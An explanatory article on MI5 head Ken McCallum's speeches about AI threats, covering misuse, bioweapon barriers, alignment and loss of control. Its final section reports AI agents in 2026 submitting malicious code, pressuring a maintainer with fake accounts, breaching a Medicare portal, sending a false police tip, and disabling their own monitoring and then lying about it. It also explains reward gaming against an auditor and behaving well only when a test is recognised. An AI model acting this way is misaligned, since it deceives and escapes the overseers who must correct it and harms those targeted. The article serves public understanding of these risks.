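# Ken McCallum, head of MI5, on security threats from advanced and autonomous AI

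## Who is Ken McCallum, and how did AI enter his public speeches?

Sir Ken McCallum has been Director General of MI5, the United Kingdom's domestic security service, since April 2020. His main public platform is the annual threat update, a speech on threats to the UK. He said little about artificial intelligence (AI) in his first years' speeches. In October 2025, he said that MI5 had to prepare for autonomous AI systems that may evade human control. An autonomous system pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each one. In October 2026, he returned to the subject and announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5.

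### MI5 and its Director General

MI5, formally the Security Service, investigates terrorism, espionage, sabotage and other covert threats at home, while the police make arrests. It also advises businesses and universities on protecting themselves. MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources. GCHQ gathers intelligence from communications and other signals, and part of it, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises the country on cyber defence. These roles overlap in practice. In his 2022 speech, published by MI5 as *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update*, McCallum described all three agencies as operating globally against terrorist groups.

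According to the government's biography page, *Director General of the Security Service (MI5) Ken McCallum*, the Director General is responsible for MI5's operations and efficiency and reports every year to the Home Secretary and the Prime Minister. He must also keep the service politically impartial and its methods proportionate.

Much of McCallum's job is deciding which leads MI5 should pursue. Taking up one means leaving others alone, as he explained in MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021). He was blunter in 2024, when Semafor's *MI5 warns UK intelligence agency 'stretched' by growing threats* (2024) quoted him on the "uncomfortable life" of choosing priorities and on the things "we just can't get to". Other people hold some of the powers his speeches touch on. A Secretary of State and a judge sign the warrants for intrusive surveillance, ministers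 set policy towards China, and Parliament writes the law. McCallum can move MI5's people and money towards AI, but he cannot license a model or tell a company how to train one.

McCallum has more technical background than his title suggests. He took a mathematics degree at the University of Glasgow and spent his first ten years at MI5 on terrorism related to Northern Ireland. He later ran the service's early cyber security work, where he built up its dealings with private companies. He ran counter-terrorism investigations for the 2012 London Olympics, then went on secondment to the business department to lead on digital issues. He also sat on the board of the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority for three years. As deputy head from 2017, he was responsible for all of MI5's investigations, and he led its response to the attempted assassination of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in 2018.

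When McCallum describes how terrorists or foreign intelligence services behave, he draws on cases that he or his staff have worked on. His career has not made him an authority on how advanced AI models behave, so for that he has to rely on what developers and government testers find.

### The annual threat update

Public speeches by the head of MI5 are fairly recent. McCallum's predecessor gave the first on camera in October 2017, according to MI5's *Director General Andrew Parker* (2017). McCallum made openness a theme of his tenure, though he has not given an update every year. The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?* notes that the 2024 update was the first since 2022. He usually speaks to an invited audience at Thames House, MI5's London headquarters, and takes questions from the media. MI5 has published his speeches on its website.

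In a 2021 speech, McCallum explained why he gives public speeches. He argued that the public deserves to know what shapes MI5's priorities, and that people who know the service better are more likely to apply to work there. He also wanted companies and researchers to make themselves harder targets. He used the speech to press for new powers, pointing out that the main espionage statute dated from 1911 and that being an undeclared foreign agent in the UK was not a crime. Parliament later passed the National Security Act. By October 2026 he could cite a man charged under the act over an alleged plan to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon, as CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports.

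McCallum's speeches contain little raw intelligence. "We will always keep our methods and techniques confidential," he said in November 2022, because exposure would endanger agents, staff and operations. The law also restricts what a Director General may release, as do live investigations. In 2026 he declined to give details of a suspected plot against the RAF Fairford airbase while inquiries continued.

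McCallum's speeches contain counts, finished cases and judgements, which deserve different amounts of trust. The cases are the easiest to check, since many have already been through a court. In 2021 he cited Dean Morrice, who had been trying to make a firearm with a 3D printer and received eighteen years in prison after a conviction for possessing explosives. The counts are at least consistent. McCallum put the number of late-stage terrorist plots that MI5 and the police had disrupted since 2017 at 27 in October 2020, 29 in July 2021, 37 in November 2022 and 43 in October 2024. But outsiders cannot see how MI5 defines "late-stage". His judgements about intent and about what may come next rest on MI5's credibility and on the bodies that scrutinise it, chiefly Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. McCallum is also an interested party, since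 he recruits and argues for powers in the same speeches. That doesn't justify dismissing him, but it is a reason to check whether each claim is a count, a case or a judgement.

### Technology in the speeches of 2020 to 2024

McCallum gave his first public address as head of MI5 on 14 October 2020. He spoke of a "nasty mix" of terrorism and hostile activity by states. According to a long summary by HSToday, a security news site, he called technology a tool for terrorists that can also tilt the odds in MI5's favour. The summary does not mention AI. He was already concerned about the theft of knowledge. *Russian and Chinese threats to UK 'growing in severity'*, published by Counter Terror Business, reports that in the middle of the pandemic he raised the threat that states posed to the integrity of British vaccine research.

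In his July 2021 speech, McCallum did not mention AI. He was worried about end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, and the company carrying it cannot. He said Facebook's plans for it would "hand a gift to the terrorists". Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, had called government objections Orwellian and compared them to a demand for a camera in every living room. McCallum used the same comparison in reply. If someone is building a bomb in a real living room, he said, MI5 asks a Secretary of State and a senior judge for a warrant to monitor it. He wanted the same procedure to work for an online living room, with the company handing over the content once a warrant was granted. He denied that this meant a back door, saying, "If you must pick a door, it's the front door."

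The weak point there is technical, because a company that can open one user's messages on a warrant must also have a way to open other users' messages. McCallum offered no design for keeping that access out of the wrong hands. He left the problem to the companies, arguing that "they have solved harder problems, when they really want to".

He was more concrete about theft, saying that foreign spies had made over 10,000 disguised approaches to people in the UK through professional networking sites and that universities were having discoveries "stolen or copied". He also promised to say more about science and technology in the months ahead. At the end of the speech, in a remark that reads oddly beside his later ones, he asked his audience to keep a sense of proportion, since nothing he had described could end "life as we know it" in Britain.

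AI appears in McCallum's speeches a year later, as a target for theft. On 6 July 2022 he shared a platform with Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, the first time the heads of the two organisations had done so in public. They spoke about China to business and academic leaders. MI5's *Joint address by MI5 and FBI Heads* (2022) mentions AI twice in McCallum's part. He listed AI with "cutting-edge tech" and advanced research among the fields whose know-how interests the Chinese Communist Party. He then named "data and AI" among the assets at stake in cases under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets the government examine company takeovers and investments.

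The examples McCallum gave around those two mentions show what he had in mind. A British engineering firm, Smith's Harlow, agreed in 2017 to transfer technology to a Chinese company in three stages. The buyer paid £3 million for the first stage, obtained more of the firm's know-how without hacking, and then abandoned the deal. Smith's Harlow went into administration in 2020. In another case, a British aviation expert answered an apparent job offer, travelled twice to China and took money for technical details of military aircraft from a "company" that Chinese intelligence officers ran. An AI laboratory is exposed to both methods. In 2022, though, McCallum worried that Britain would lose an advantage, and he did not discuss what stolen AI systems might do.

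That November he gave his second update in the first year of the Ukraine war, if the July address counts as one. He didn't mention AI or encryption by name. He came closest when he spoke about analysing data better and mentioned a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

McCallum gave no threat update in 2023. In October he travelled to Stanford University in California, close to many of the companies the chiefs wanted to reach, for the first joint public appearance by the domestic intelligence chiefs of the Five Eyes, the alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They warned of a "sharp rise" in attempts by states to steal intellectual property and offered businesses five security principles, according to The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of 'sharp rise' in commercial espionage* (2023).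 McCallum told the BBC that Chinese spies had by then approached more than 20,000 people in the UK, a figure repeated in Mining Technology's *Over 20000 UK businesses at risk of Chinese espionage warns MI5 chief*. The 2021 figure was about half as large but covered foreign spies in general, so the two are not directly comparable.

By October 2024 he was describing AI as a tool that MI5 itself used. According to techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024), a summary by the trade body for the British technology industry, the service used AI "lawfully and ethically" to pick out threats from an "avalanche of information". The summary does not mention AI as a danger. Later that month he returned to the subject of theft. In a statement that the NCSC published with new Five Eyes advice for start-ups, he named China among the states working to steal start-ups' intellectual property.

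### The setting of the 2025 and 2026 speeches

MI5 was already short of capacity when McCallum warned about AI as a threat. In October 2025 he spoke of the biggest shift in MI5's mission since the attacks of 11 September 2001, with terrorism investigations at near-record volume and state threats rising fast. State threats are hostile acts by or for foreign governments, such as espionage, sabotage, cyberattacks and plots against people. Paton Walsh (2025) reported for CNN in *'A new era'* that the number of people MI5 was investigating over state threats had risen by 35 percent in a year.

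A year later McCallum said the state-threat caseload had quadrupled in a decade. MI5 was putting more resources into state threats than it had during the Cold War, and the work was now about as large as counter-terrorism. He called Russia "aggressor number one" and said operations connected to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests in the UK.

These figures are hard to combine into a single trend because they measure different things. In 2024 McCallum reported a 48 percent rise in state-threat investigations, in 2025 a 35 percent rise in people under investigation, and in 2026 a quadrupled caseload. If the three measures moved together, the first two rises would amount to a doubling in two years, one of the two doublings that make up the decade's fourfold growth. But they may not have, and press accounts give the percentages without the totals. The caseload also depends on how hard MI5 looks.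 In July 2022 McCallum said that MI5 had more than doubled its effort against Chinese activity and was running seven times as many such investigations as in 2018. A growing caseload therefore partly reflects MI5's own effort. The arrests and convictions make it implausible that this explains the whole increase, but the threat need not have grown fourfold.

McCallum still gave AI a firm place in his 2026 speech. He spoke of resilience in infrastructure, society and technology, the last of which concerned AI in particular, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026). Farah Pandith, the extremism expert whose views that article presents, welcomed the attention to AI but thought McCallum had given too little weight to a more familiar technology, the algorithms that feed extremist material to teenagers.

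### Misuse and loss of control

McCallum now talks about two different dangers from AI. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) covers them separately, first what attackers do with the technology, then AI as a risk "in itself".

Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately by using AI as a tool, such as when a terrorist asks a chatbot to help plan an attack or a foreign intelligence service has a model write its propaganda. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. This can happen without an attacker. For example, a company might give a system an ordinary task, and the system might pursue it in a way nobody intended, such as by getting round the restrictions meant to contain it.

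A single case can involve both misuse and loss of control. For example, a criminal might set an autonomous system to break into computer networks and then find that it no longer responds to commands. An error that an operator notices and corrects at once is neither, even if it does some damage.

MI5's methods are suited to investigating people with secrets. Its officers recruit agents, follow suspects, obtain warrants and pass evidence to the police. These methods can work against a plotter who uses AI, but it is much less clear what a surveillance team would do about an AI system with no plotter behind it. The engineers running the system would probably be the first to notice something wrong.

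## What does he say terrorists and hostile states do with AI?

McCallum (2025) discussed the misuse of AI in two sentences near the end of *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, a speech mostly about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He said that would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and that states "exploit AI to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyber attacks". He described terrorists as trying to use AI and states as already succeeding, but gave no examples of either.

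*MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) quotes McCallum as saying in October 2026 that MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He also spoke of AI-enabled drones, propaganda tailored to each person, and a contest between cyber attackers and defenders that AI was "supercharging". Bioweapons worried him most, though he was describing something that had not yet happened.

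| Speech | Claim | How he presented it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Terrorists use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance | Attempted |
| 2025 | States use AI to manipulate elections | Observed, with no claim that a result changed |
| 2025 | States use AI to sharpen cyberattacks | Observed |
| 2026 | Terrorists use AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methods | Attempted, by people MI5 had caught |
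| 2026 | AI intensifies the contest between cyber attackers and defenders | Observed |
| 2026 | AI produces propaganda tailored to individuals | A present ability of the technology |
| 2026 | AI-enabled drones add to the threat | A new difficulty, of unstated extent |
| 2026 | AI helps someone make a bioweapon | Possible, "not yet realised" |

### Planning an attack

Between the two speeches, McCallum moved from a general remark about would-be terrorists to a claim about MI5's own cases. The later claim is easier to support, since investigators who catch a plotter can often read the plotter's messages and search their devices. But in the remarks that Constantin and Reuters report, he gave no number of cases and did not say whether AI had made any of these people more dangerous. Someone who asks a chatbot about the layout of a public building may get only what they could have found with a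 search engine in an afternoon, so the request, though good evidence of intent, is weak evidence that AI helped.

The remark about drones is even vaguer. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quotes McCallum as mentioning the drones alongside the terrorists, as "a new twist". AI can let a drone steer itself or recognise a target without a constant radio link to a pilot, which makes jamming the link less useful as a defence. According to CNN, McCallum accused Moscow of a recent attempt to destroy a cargo plane in Germany with a drone carrying explosives. The words CNN quotes don't suggest that the drone used AI, so the case supports a warning about drones more than one about AI.

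### Propaganda, elections and the algorithm question

Propaganda is the clearest example of terrorists using AI, rather than only trying to. After the 2024 attack on a concert venue in Russia, a platform affiliated with the so-called Islamic State carried a video of an AI-generated news anchor in a helmet and combat fatigues. Supporters of the group had created the anchor for a series called News Harvest. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Farah Pandith cites a US Department of Homeland Security report that drew attention to the video, and says any militant group with internet access can now make highly personalised material. When McCallum said a year earlier that terrorists "try" to use AI for propaganda, he was if anything being cautious.

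Propaganda is easier to document than its effects. A model can write a different message for every recipient at almost no cost, but each recipient still has to see the message, believe it and act on it. McCallum said that states use AI "to manipulate elections", which describes their aim, but he named no election whose outcome they had changed. Elsewhere in the 2025 speech, he described attempts by Russia-based figures to stir up violence and division in the UK through online platforms, and judged the attempts "largely unsuccessful". He did not say whether those figures used AI.

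Pandith complains that McCallum gave too little weight to algorithms, the software that decides which posts and videos a user sees next. A feed that keeps offering a teenager more of what held their attention can surround them with extremist material they never looked for. She says McCallum made only "passing references" to "polarizing algorithms" and to what they feed teenagers in their bedrooms. She also points out that he never used the word "hate", although recorded hate crimes in England and Wales rose 7 percent in the year to March 2026, with larger rises in religious hate crimes against Muslims and in hate crimes against Jewish people.

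By her own account, he did not ignore the problem. He said that extreme right-wing terrorism "continues to skew young, driven by the internet", and mentioned a thirteen-year-old whom MI5 was investigating. He had gone further in a 2025 speech, reporting that one in five of the previous year's 232 terrorism arrests were of children under 17. He also announced an Interventions Centre of Expertise in that speech, which brings in professionals from outside the security services to deal with adolescents and people with mental illness. The criticism therefore applies more to his 2026 speech than to his overall record.

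It still has some force, because that centre works with young people after they have come to the authorities' attention and does nothing about the feeds. Recommendation algorithms also fit awkwardly into McCallum's categories of AI danger, because a feed can push a teenager towards extremism without anyone misusing it or losing control of it. It may be working as the company intended. Changing it is a job for the companies, ministers and regulators, which may be why McCallum kept his remarks short, though he has publicly lobbied technology companies before, over encryption.

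### Cyberattacks

McCallum's 2026 claim about cybersecurity covered both attackers and defenders. AFP's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Today AI is already supercharging the cybersecurity contest." A model that reads computer code well can find flaws that attackers could use to break in or that the software's maker could fix.

The NCSC's experts think AI helps attackers more than defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on a September blog post by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. Chismon argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. He began from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. Defenders'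 problems are not only technical. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server can move on to the next one, but a hospital that lets an agent rewrite its network settings has to keep treating patients in the meantime, and someone has to answer for any outage.

Attacks had not surged by the time Chismon wrote. In June the Five Eyes alliance had warned that the most advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches, which fix security flaws, at record rates, but Martin noted that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, The Week's *Are we entering a new normal of cyberattack threats?* (2026) described a rise in disruptive hacks by hostile states and criminal gangs, driven by AI and geopolitics. The two accounts, written seven weeks apart, can both be right, because attacks can increase more slowly than patches.

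Around the time of McCallum's 2025 speech, the NCSC's annual review recorded a 50 percent increase in highly significant cyber incidents, according to HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025*. The review attributed the threat to capable states and ransomware gangs as well as to AI, so the increase doesn't show how much AI contributed. The head of the NCSC has since blamed hostile states for three quarters of cyberattacks on UK infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That supports what McCallum says about who is attacking, but it doesn't identify the tools they use.

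The NCSC's own forecast, which RUSI also reports, is that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. In the British government's standard scale of probability words, "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 percent. A known vulnerability is a flaw that someone has already found and recorded, often with a patch available. Legacy technology is old equipment that its operators can't easily update, such as a control system in a water works that has to run all day. The record patching of 2026 could make this problem worse, because an attacker can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then target everyone who hasn't installed it. AI makes this quicker, and the oldest systems stay exposed the longest.

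So McCallum's "already" is well supported on how fast people find and fix flaws. But the NCSC was still only forecasting serious damage to the services people depend on. So was another British spy chief in December, whose warning of "broad, complex cyber disruption ahead" appears in Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026).

### Bioweapons

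A bioweapon harms people with a pathogen, such as a disease-causing bacterium or virus, or with a toxin from a living thing. Reuters reported that McCallum's greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists might use AI to help develop a bioweapon or even create new pathogens. He said that AI could "change the stakes" here and that this potential was "not yet realised". According to CNN, he also said that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could become more capable if governments failed to put effective guardrails around the technology.

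A general chatbot can explain published research and answer follow-up questions, which might narrow the gap between a novice and a trained biologist. A specialised design tool, trained on biological data, can propose new proteins or genetic sequences, but it is most useful to people who are already trained, because its user has to know what to ask for and how to test the result.

Both have good uses, which makes them hard to restrict. A Google DeepMind researcher pointed out that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). A company that blocks too many questions gets in the way of people working on medicines, but one that blocks too few relies on its users' good intentions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has acknowledged that users asked its model how to make dangerous pathogens, according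 to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to bioweapons"), an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. Some may have been curious or checking whether the model would refuse. The article also says that many scientists think current safeguards are enough.

It also cites a drug-discovery system that could generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours when set to seek harmful molecules instead of avoiding them. The danger is smaller than that number suggests. These were chemicals, not germs, and a molecule on a computer's list is far from a weapon because someone still has to make it.

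Filippa Lentzos of King's College London made this point more generally to the Guardian the day after McCallum's speech, in remarks that Constantin relays. She said that information is only one part of the problem, and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain big barriers. Know-how includes the practical skill people gain in a laboratory, where a procedure that looks simple on paper fails for reasons nobody wrote down. Materials and equipment cost money, and buying them can attract attention. Delivery means getting a living and often fragile agent to its victims while it is still infectious. AI might help with some of the know-how, but it does much less to help with materials, equipment and delivery.

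McCallum spoke of low-sophistication actors, but Lentzos is more immediately concerned about states and well-resourced groups, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there".

Some invented numbers show how both could be partly right. Suppose a lone plotter has a one in ten chance of getting past each of the four barriers, and the barriers are independent. The plotter then has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past all four. If AI raises the chance of getting past the know-how barrier to one in two, the overall chance becomes one in 2,000, which is five times higher but still tiny. Now take a well-funded group with an 80 percent chance each on materials, equipment and delivery, and a 50 percent chance on know-how. Its overall chance is about 26 percent. If AI raises its know-how chance to 80 percent as well, the overall chance rises to about 41 percent. That is less than double, but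 the added danger is hundreds of times greater than from the lone plotter.

On those numbers, Lentzos is right unless lone plotters vastly outnumber capable groups or AI begins to lower several barriers at once. McCallum has some reason to think about the number of plotters. He said in 2025 that MI5's terrorism investigators mostly deal with individuals and small groups, so these are the people he would expect to seek a chatbot's help with an attack. Other agencies mostly deal with states' weapons laboratories. But few of the individuals MI5 investigates can have the money or training for this kind of attack, and better instruction from AI would not give them a laboratory.

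The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, found stronger performance on biology questions, but the models still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists routinely use to carry genes into cells, so designing one is everyday laboratory work and nowhere near making a weapon. The results fit Lentzos's view, since a novice can't spot the mistakes in a partly correct design the way a trained biologist can. This offers limited comfort, because the next generation of models may not make those mistakes, and barriers outside the computer are likely to last longer.

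McCallum's mention of new pathogens has some basis in recent research. Guerra (2026) wrote in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an opinion article, that scientists recently showed AI can be used to produce novel viruses. The article calls for a layered system of defence before such abilities become "undeniably advanced". The scientists had the training and equipment that Lentzos has in mind. Layers matter because no single safeguard covers everyone. A chatbot that refuses dangerous questions doesn't stop someone who uses a model without such limits. A supplier that checks orders for synthetic DNA might stop that person, and if the supplier misses the order, doctors who recognise an unusual outbreak early can still limit the deaths.

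## What does he say about AI systems that escape human control?

In October 2025 McCallum argued only that MI5 should prepare for AI that people might fail to control. In October 2026 he raised the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act as people intend and in human interests, and observed that nobody has ever had to face anything more intelligent than a human. In the summer of 2026, AI models had acted on real websites and software projects in ways the models' developers did not intend, so his warnings can now be compared with some real events.

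### The argument of October 2025

McCallum gave the 2025 warning in about 150 words near the end of the speech, after discussing terrorists, hostile states and MI5's own use of AI. He said that MI5 had spent more than a century out-innovating its "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries", and that it now had to consider the dangers that might one day come from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

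McCallum limited his claim carefully, calling the risks "potential" and "future" and saying that the systems "may" evade control. Oversight, which means seeing what a system is doing, is different from control, which means being able to change or stop it. An AI agent that works faster than anyone can read its logs has escaped oversight, even if people can still switch it off. If a system has copied itself onto computers its owner can't reach, it has escaped control, even if everyone can watch what it does.

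McCallum wanted people to take the risk seriously without imagining a science-fiction film. He said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of "hype and scare-mongering". He was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", he said, and he called himself "on the whole, a tech optimist". Insurance Journal (2025) set these remarks beside warnings from technology leaders about a "Terminator" future, a reference to the films in which a self-aware AI tries to wipe out humanity.

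With the gaps filled in, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable.
2. Some autonomous systems may escape human oversight and control.
3. A system like that could do harm without meaning to.
4. Organisations that defend the country should think about serious harms before they happen.
5. So MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should be thinking about this one now, and to ignore it would be reckless.

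McCallum's warning depends mostly on the claim that AI systems may escape human control, and in 2025 he offered no evidence for it. Hardly anyone would dispute his other claim, that AI is becoming more capable.

"Artificial intelligence may never 'mean' us harm," McCallum said, but it could still cause harm. This answers the common objection that a machine has no desires and so cannot be a threat. A faulty valve can also cause harm without intent, but an AI agent can try another route when something blocks the first. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a website running fast, and the agent switches off a security scan that was slowing the site down. The agent acted without malice, but the website is now easier to break into.

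McCallum left the fourth step mostly implicit. He said only that "you would expect" organisations like his to be thinking about what "Defending the Realm" might require in the years ahead. That is a reasonable expectation of a security service, but it doesn't establish how much thinking is enough.

The word "reckless" suits this kind of argument because people can be reckless about unlikely dangers. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend will usually meet nobody, but is still reckless because the driver knows about the danger, the harm would be severe, and waiting would be only a small inconvenience.

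The strength of his case for preparing depends on how likely and how damaging the event would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparation costs £10 million a year and would prevent a tenth of the damage from an event that would otherwise cost the country £10 billion. Preparation would save £1 billion if the event happened, so it is worth paying for if the yearly chance is above 1 percent. If the event would cost £100 billion, the yearly chance only has to be above 0.1 percent.

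McCallum gave no figures for the cost, the damage or the probability, and no date more specific than "the years ahead". His argument therefore supports some preparation, but no particular amount. It can easily justify a few analysts, but without numbers it can't justify moving hundreds of investigators away from terrorism. The same reasoning can also justify preparing for almost any disaster that is bad enough, so AI should take priority over others only if there is good reason to think that systems can escape control.

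Press reports sometimes left out McCallum's caveats. The Independent (2025) opened its report by saying that British spies had begun work on the potential risk from "rogue" AI. McCallum had not used that word, which suggests a machine with a will of its own, and he had taken care not to describe AI that way. The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* gave AI one sentence, about its benefits and the recklessness of ignoring its potential for harm, and did not mention loss of control.

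### Alignment and the smarter actor

A year later McCallum gave a different reason to worry. He said that in all of history people have had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are", one "capable of out-thinking us" (quoted by Constantin). According to Reuters, he called this the problem "put at its simplest".

The simple version doesn't explain why greater intelligence should make alignment harder. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that human or automated checkers approve of. This teaches a system to produce work that passes the check, which is the same as doing good work only if the checker can tell good work from bad. For example, a company might train an AI bookkeeper by rewarding it whenever its accounts pass an audit. A weak system can't fool the auditor, so its best way to earn the reward is to keep honest accounts. A much stronger system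 might find it easier to produce accounts that only look honest, and the auditor would still approve them.

Normally, when software does the wrong thing, somebody notices and fixes it. If a system can out-think the people checking it, they will do both less reliably. Developers would then have to get its aims right before they depended on it, and they would have trouble telling whether they had succeeded.

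McCallum's appeal to history is weaker than it sounds, because without a precedent there is no record of either disaster or safety. The lack of precedent is also open to dispute. Chess programs have outplayed the best human players for decades without threatening anyone, and large organisations can know and do far more than any individual. McCallum could reply that a chess program acts only on a chessboard, and that organisations are made of people, whom MI5 can recruit, follow or help to prosecute. His claim was about an *actor*, something that pursues its own course in the world. Even so, the lack of a precedent for such an actor doesn't show that anyone will face one soon.

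McCallum's use of "actor" for AI in 2026 was a change from 2025, when he spoke of AI "systems" and kept "actors" for hostile states. He also spoke in 2025 of MI5 out-innovating its adversaries, but by 2026 he was describing something that might out-think everybody.

McCallum's reasoning changed more between 2025 and 2026 than his vocabulary did. A system could escape oversight in the way he described in 2025 without being very intelligent. It may only need too many permissions and too little supervision. His 2026 remark is about a gap in ability between people and machines, which calls for different remedies. Access limits, activity logs and a reliable off switch help with a badly supervised agent, but they might not work against a system smarter than the people who designed them. Much more would then depend on how developers had trained the system.

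It is harder to say how much more urgent he thinks the danger has become. In 2025 he asked for deep thinking about it, and in 2026 he announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre. But the centre also deals with misuse, so its creation doesn't show how concerned he is about loss of control. His remark that bioweapons worry him most doesn't show this either, because he was ranking kinds of misuse. He has not publicly said whether misuse or loss of control worries him more.

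In the remarks that Reuters, CNN and Constantin report, McCallum again gave no probability or date. He still seemed wary of exaggeration, since he said that the new centre would "separate the bluster from the realities". Loss of control again got little attention in some of the coverage. CNN's report, for example, does not mention the alignment problem.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2025, the claim was only that AI systems "may" escape control, but by the time McCallum spoke in October 2026, there was some evidence to examine.

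In July, AISI ran a cyber security test on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with live internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

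The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. This is a good illustration of the alignment problem, because the model had the information that the attack was wrong and could still carry it out.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether the models have improved or have become better at recognising a test and behaving well during it.

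On 9 October, four days before McCallum's speech, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

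OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had published 19 such cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Later in September, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

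On 13 October, the day of McCallum's speech, OpenAI told MPs in evidence that more incidents of rogue AI might come to light. Constantin quotes the words "I cannot assure the committee". The statement is partly ordinary caution, since no company can promise that it has found every fault in its products. But it also means that a leading developer could not be sure it knew everything its own systems had done, which is a gap in oversight whether or not it had control of them.

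The case closest to McCallum's 2025 wording became public a week after his 2026 speech. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent incidents in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries so hard to finish a task that it treats the safeguards as another obstacle. The company also said it had no satisfying explanation.

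McCallum could not have had that disclosure in mind on 13 October. He could have known about the July test, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's disclosure, but Reuters, CNN and Constantin do not report him citing any of them. Saying that they shaped his remarks would be a guess.

These cases do strengthen his 2025 argument at its weakest point, because autonomous systems have now acted outside human oversight on real targets. In two of the cases, the people affected took months to find out. The developers' preferred explanation also fits his view of intent, since an agent that works around a restriction to finish a task need not mean any harm.

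But none of these incidents is clearly a full loss of control, which would mean that people could not readily correct or stop the system. Anthropic cut off internet access and OpenAI stopped training, and both measures apparently worked. The known damage was small. The 19 cases also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents carried out or how hard the company looked for problems. Counting cases also makes a company that searches carefully and publishes what it finds look worse than one that does neither.

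The incidents offer less support for his 2026 remarks. Fake accounts and false denials are deceptive, and deception is part of what makes a smarter system alarming, but people discovered these. So far the evidence shows persistent systems under poor supervision, which is closer to what McCallum described in 2025 than to an actor that can out-think everyone.

### Is it hype?

Dominic Adler complained that McCallum's 2026 speech "read like the script of a spy movie", although McCallum had disowned Hollywood scenarios a year earlier. Adler's examples were terrorists using AI, drones and bioweapons, and his main complaint was that MI5 was unprepared for foreign terrorism. He did not single out the warning about smarter machines.

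Another objection is that talk of future AI distracts from present harm. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Farah Pandith complained that the present harm done by algorithms was neglected, but she did not blame the passage on alignment. It would be hard to do so, because the whole warning about loss of control took up 150 words of a 2025 speech that was otherwise almost entirely about existing threats. The objection would become serious if MI5's work on AI agents grew large, because that work would take staff and money from investigating threats such as bomb plots, and MI5 already has more leads than it can follow.

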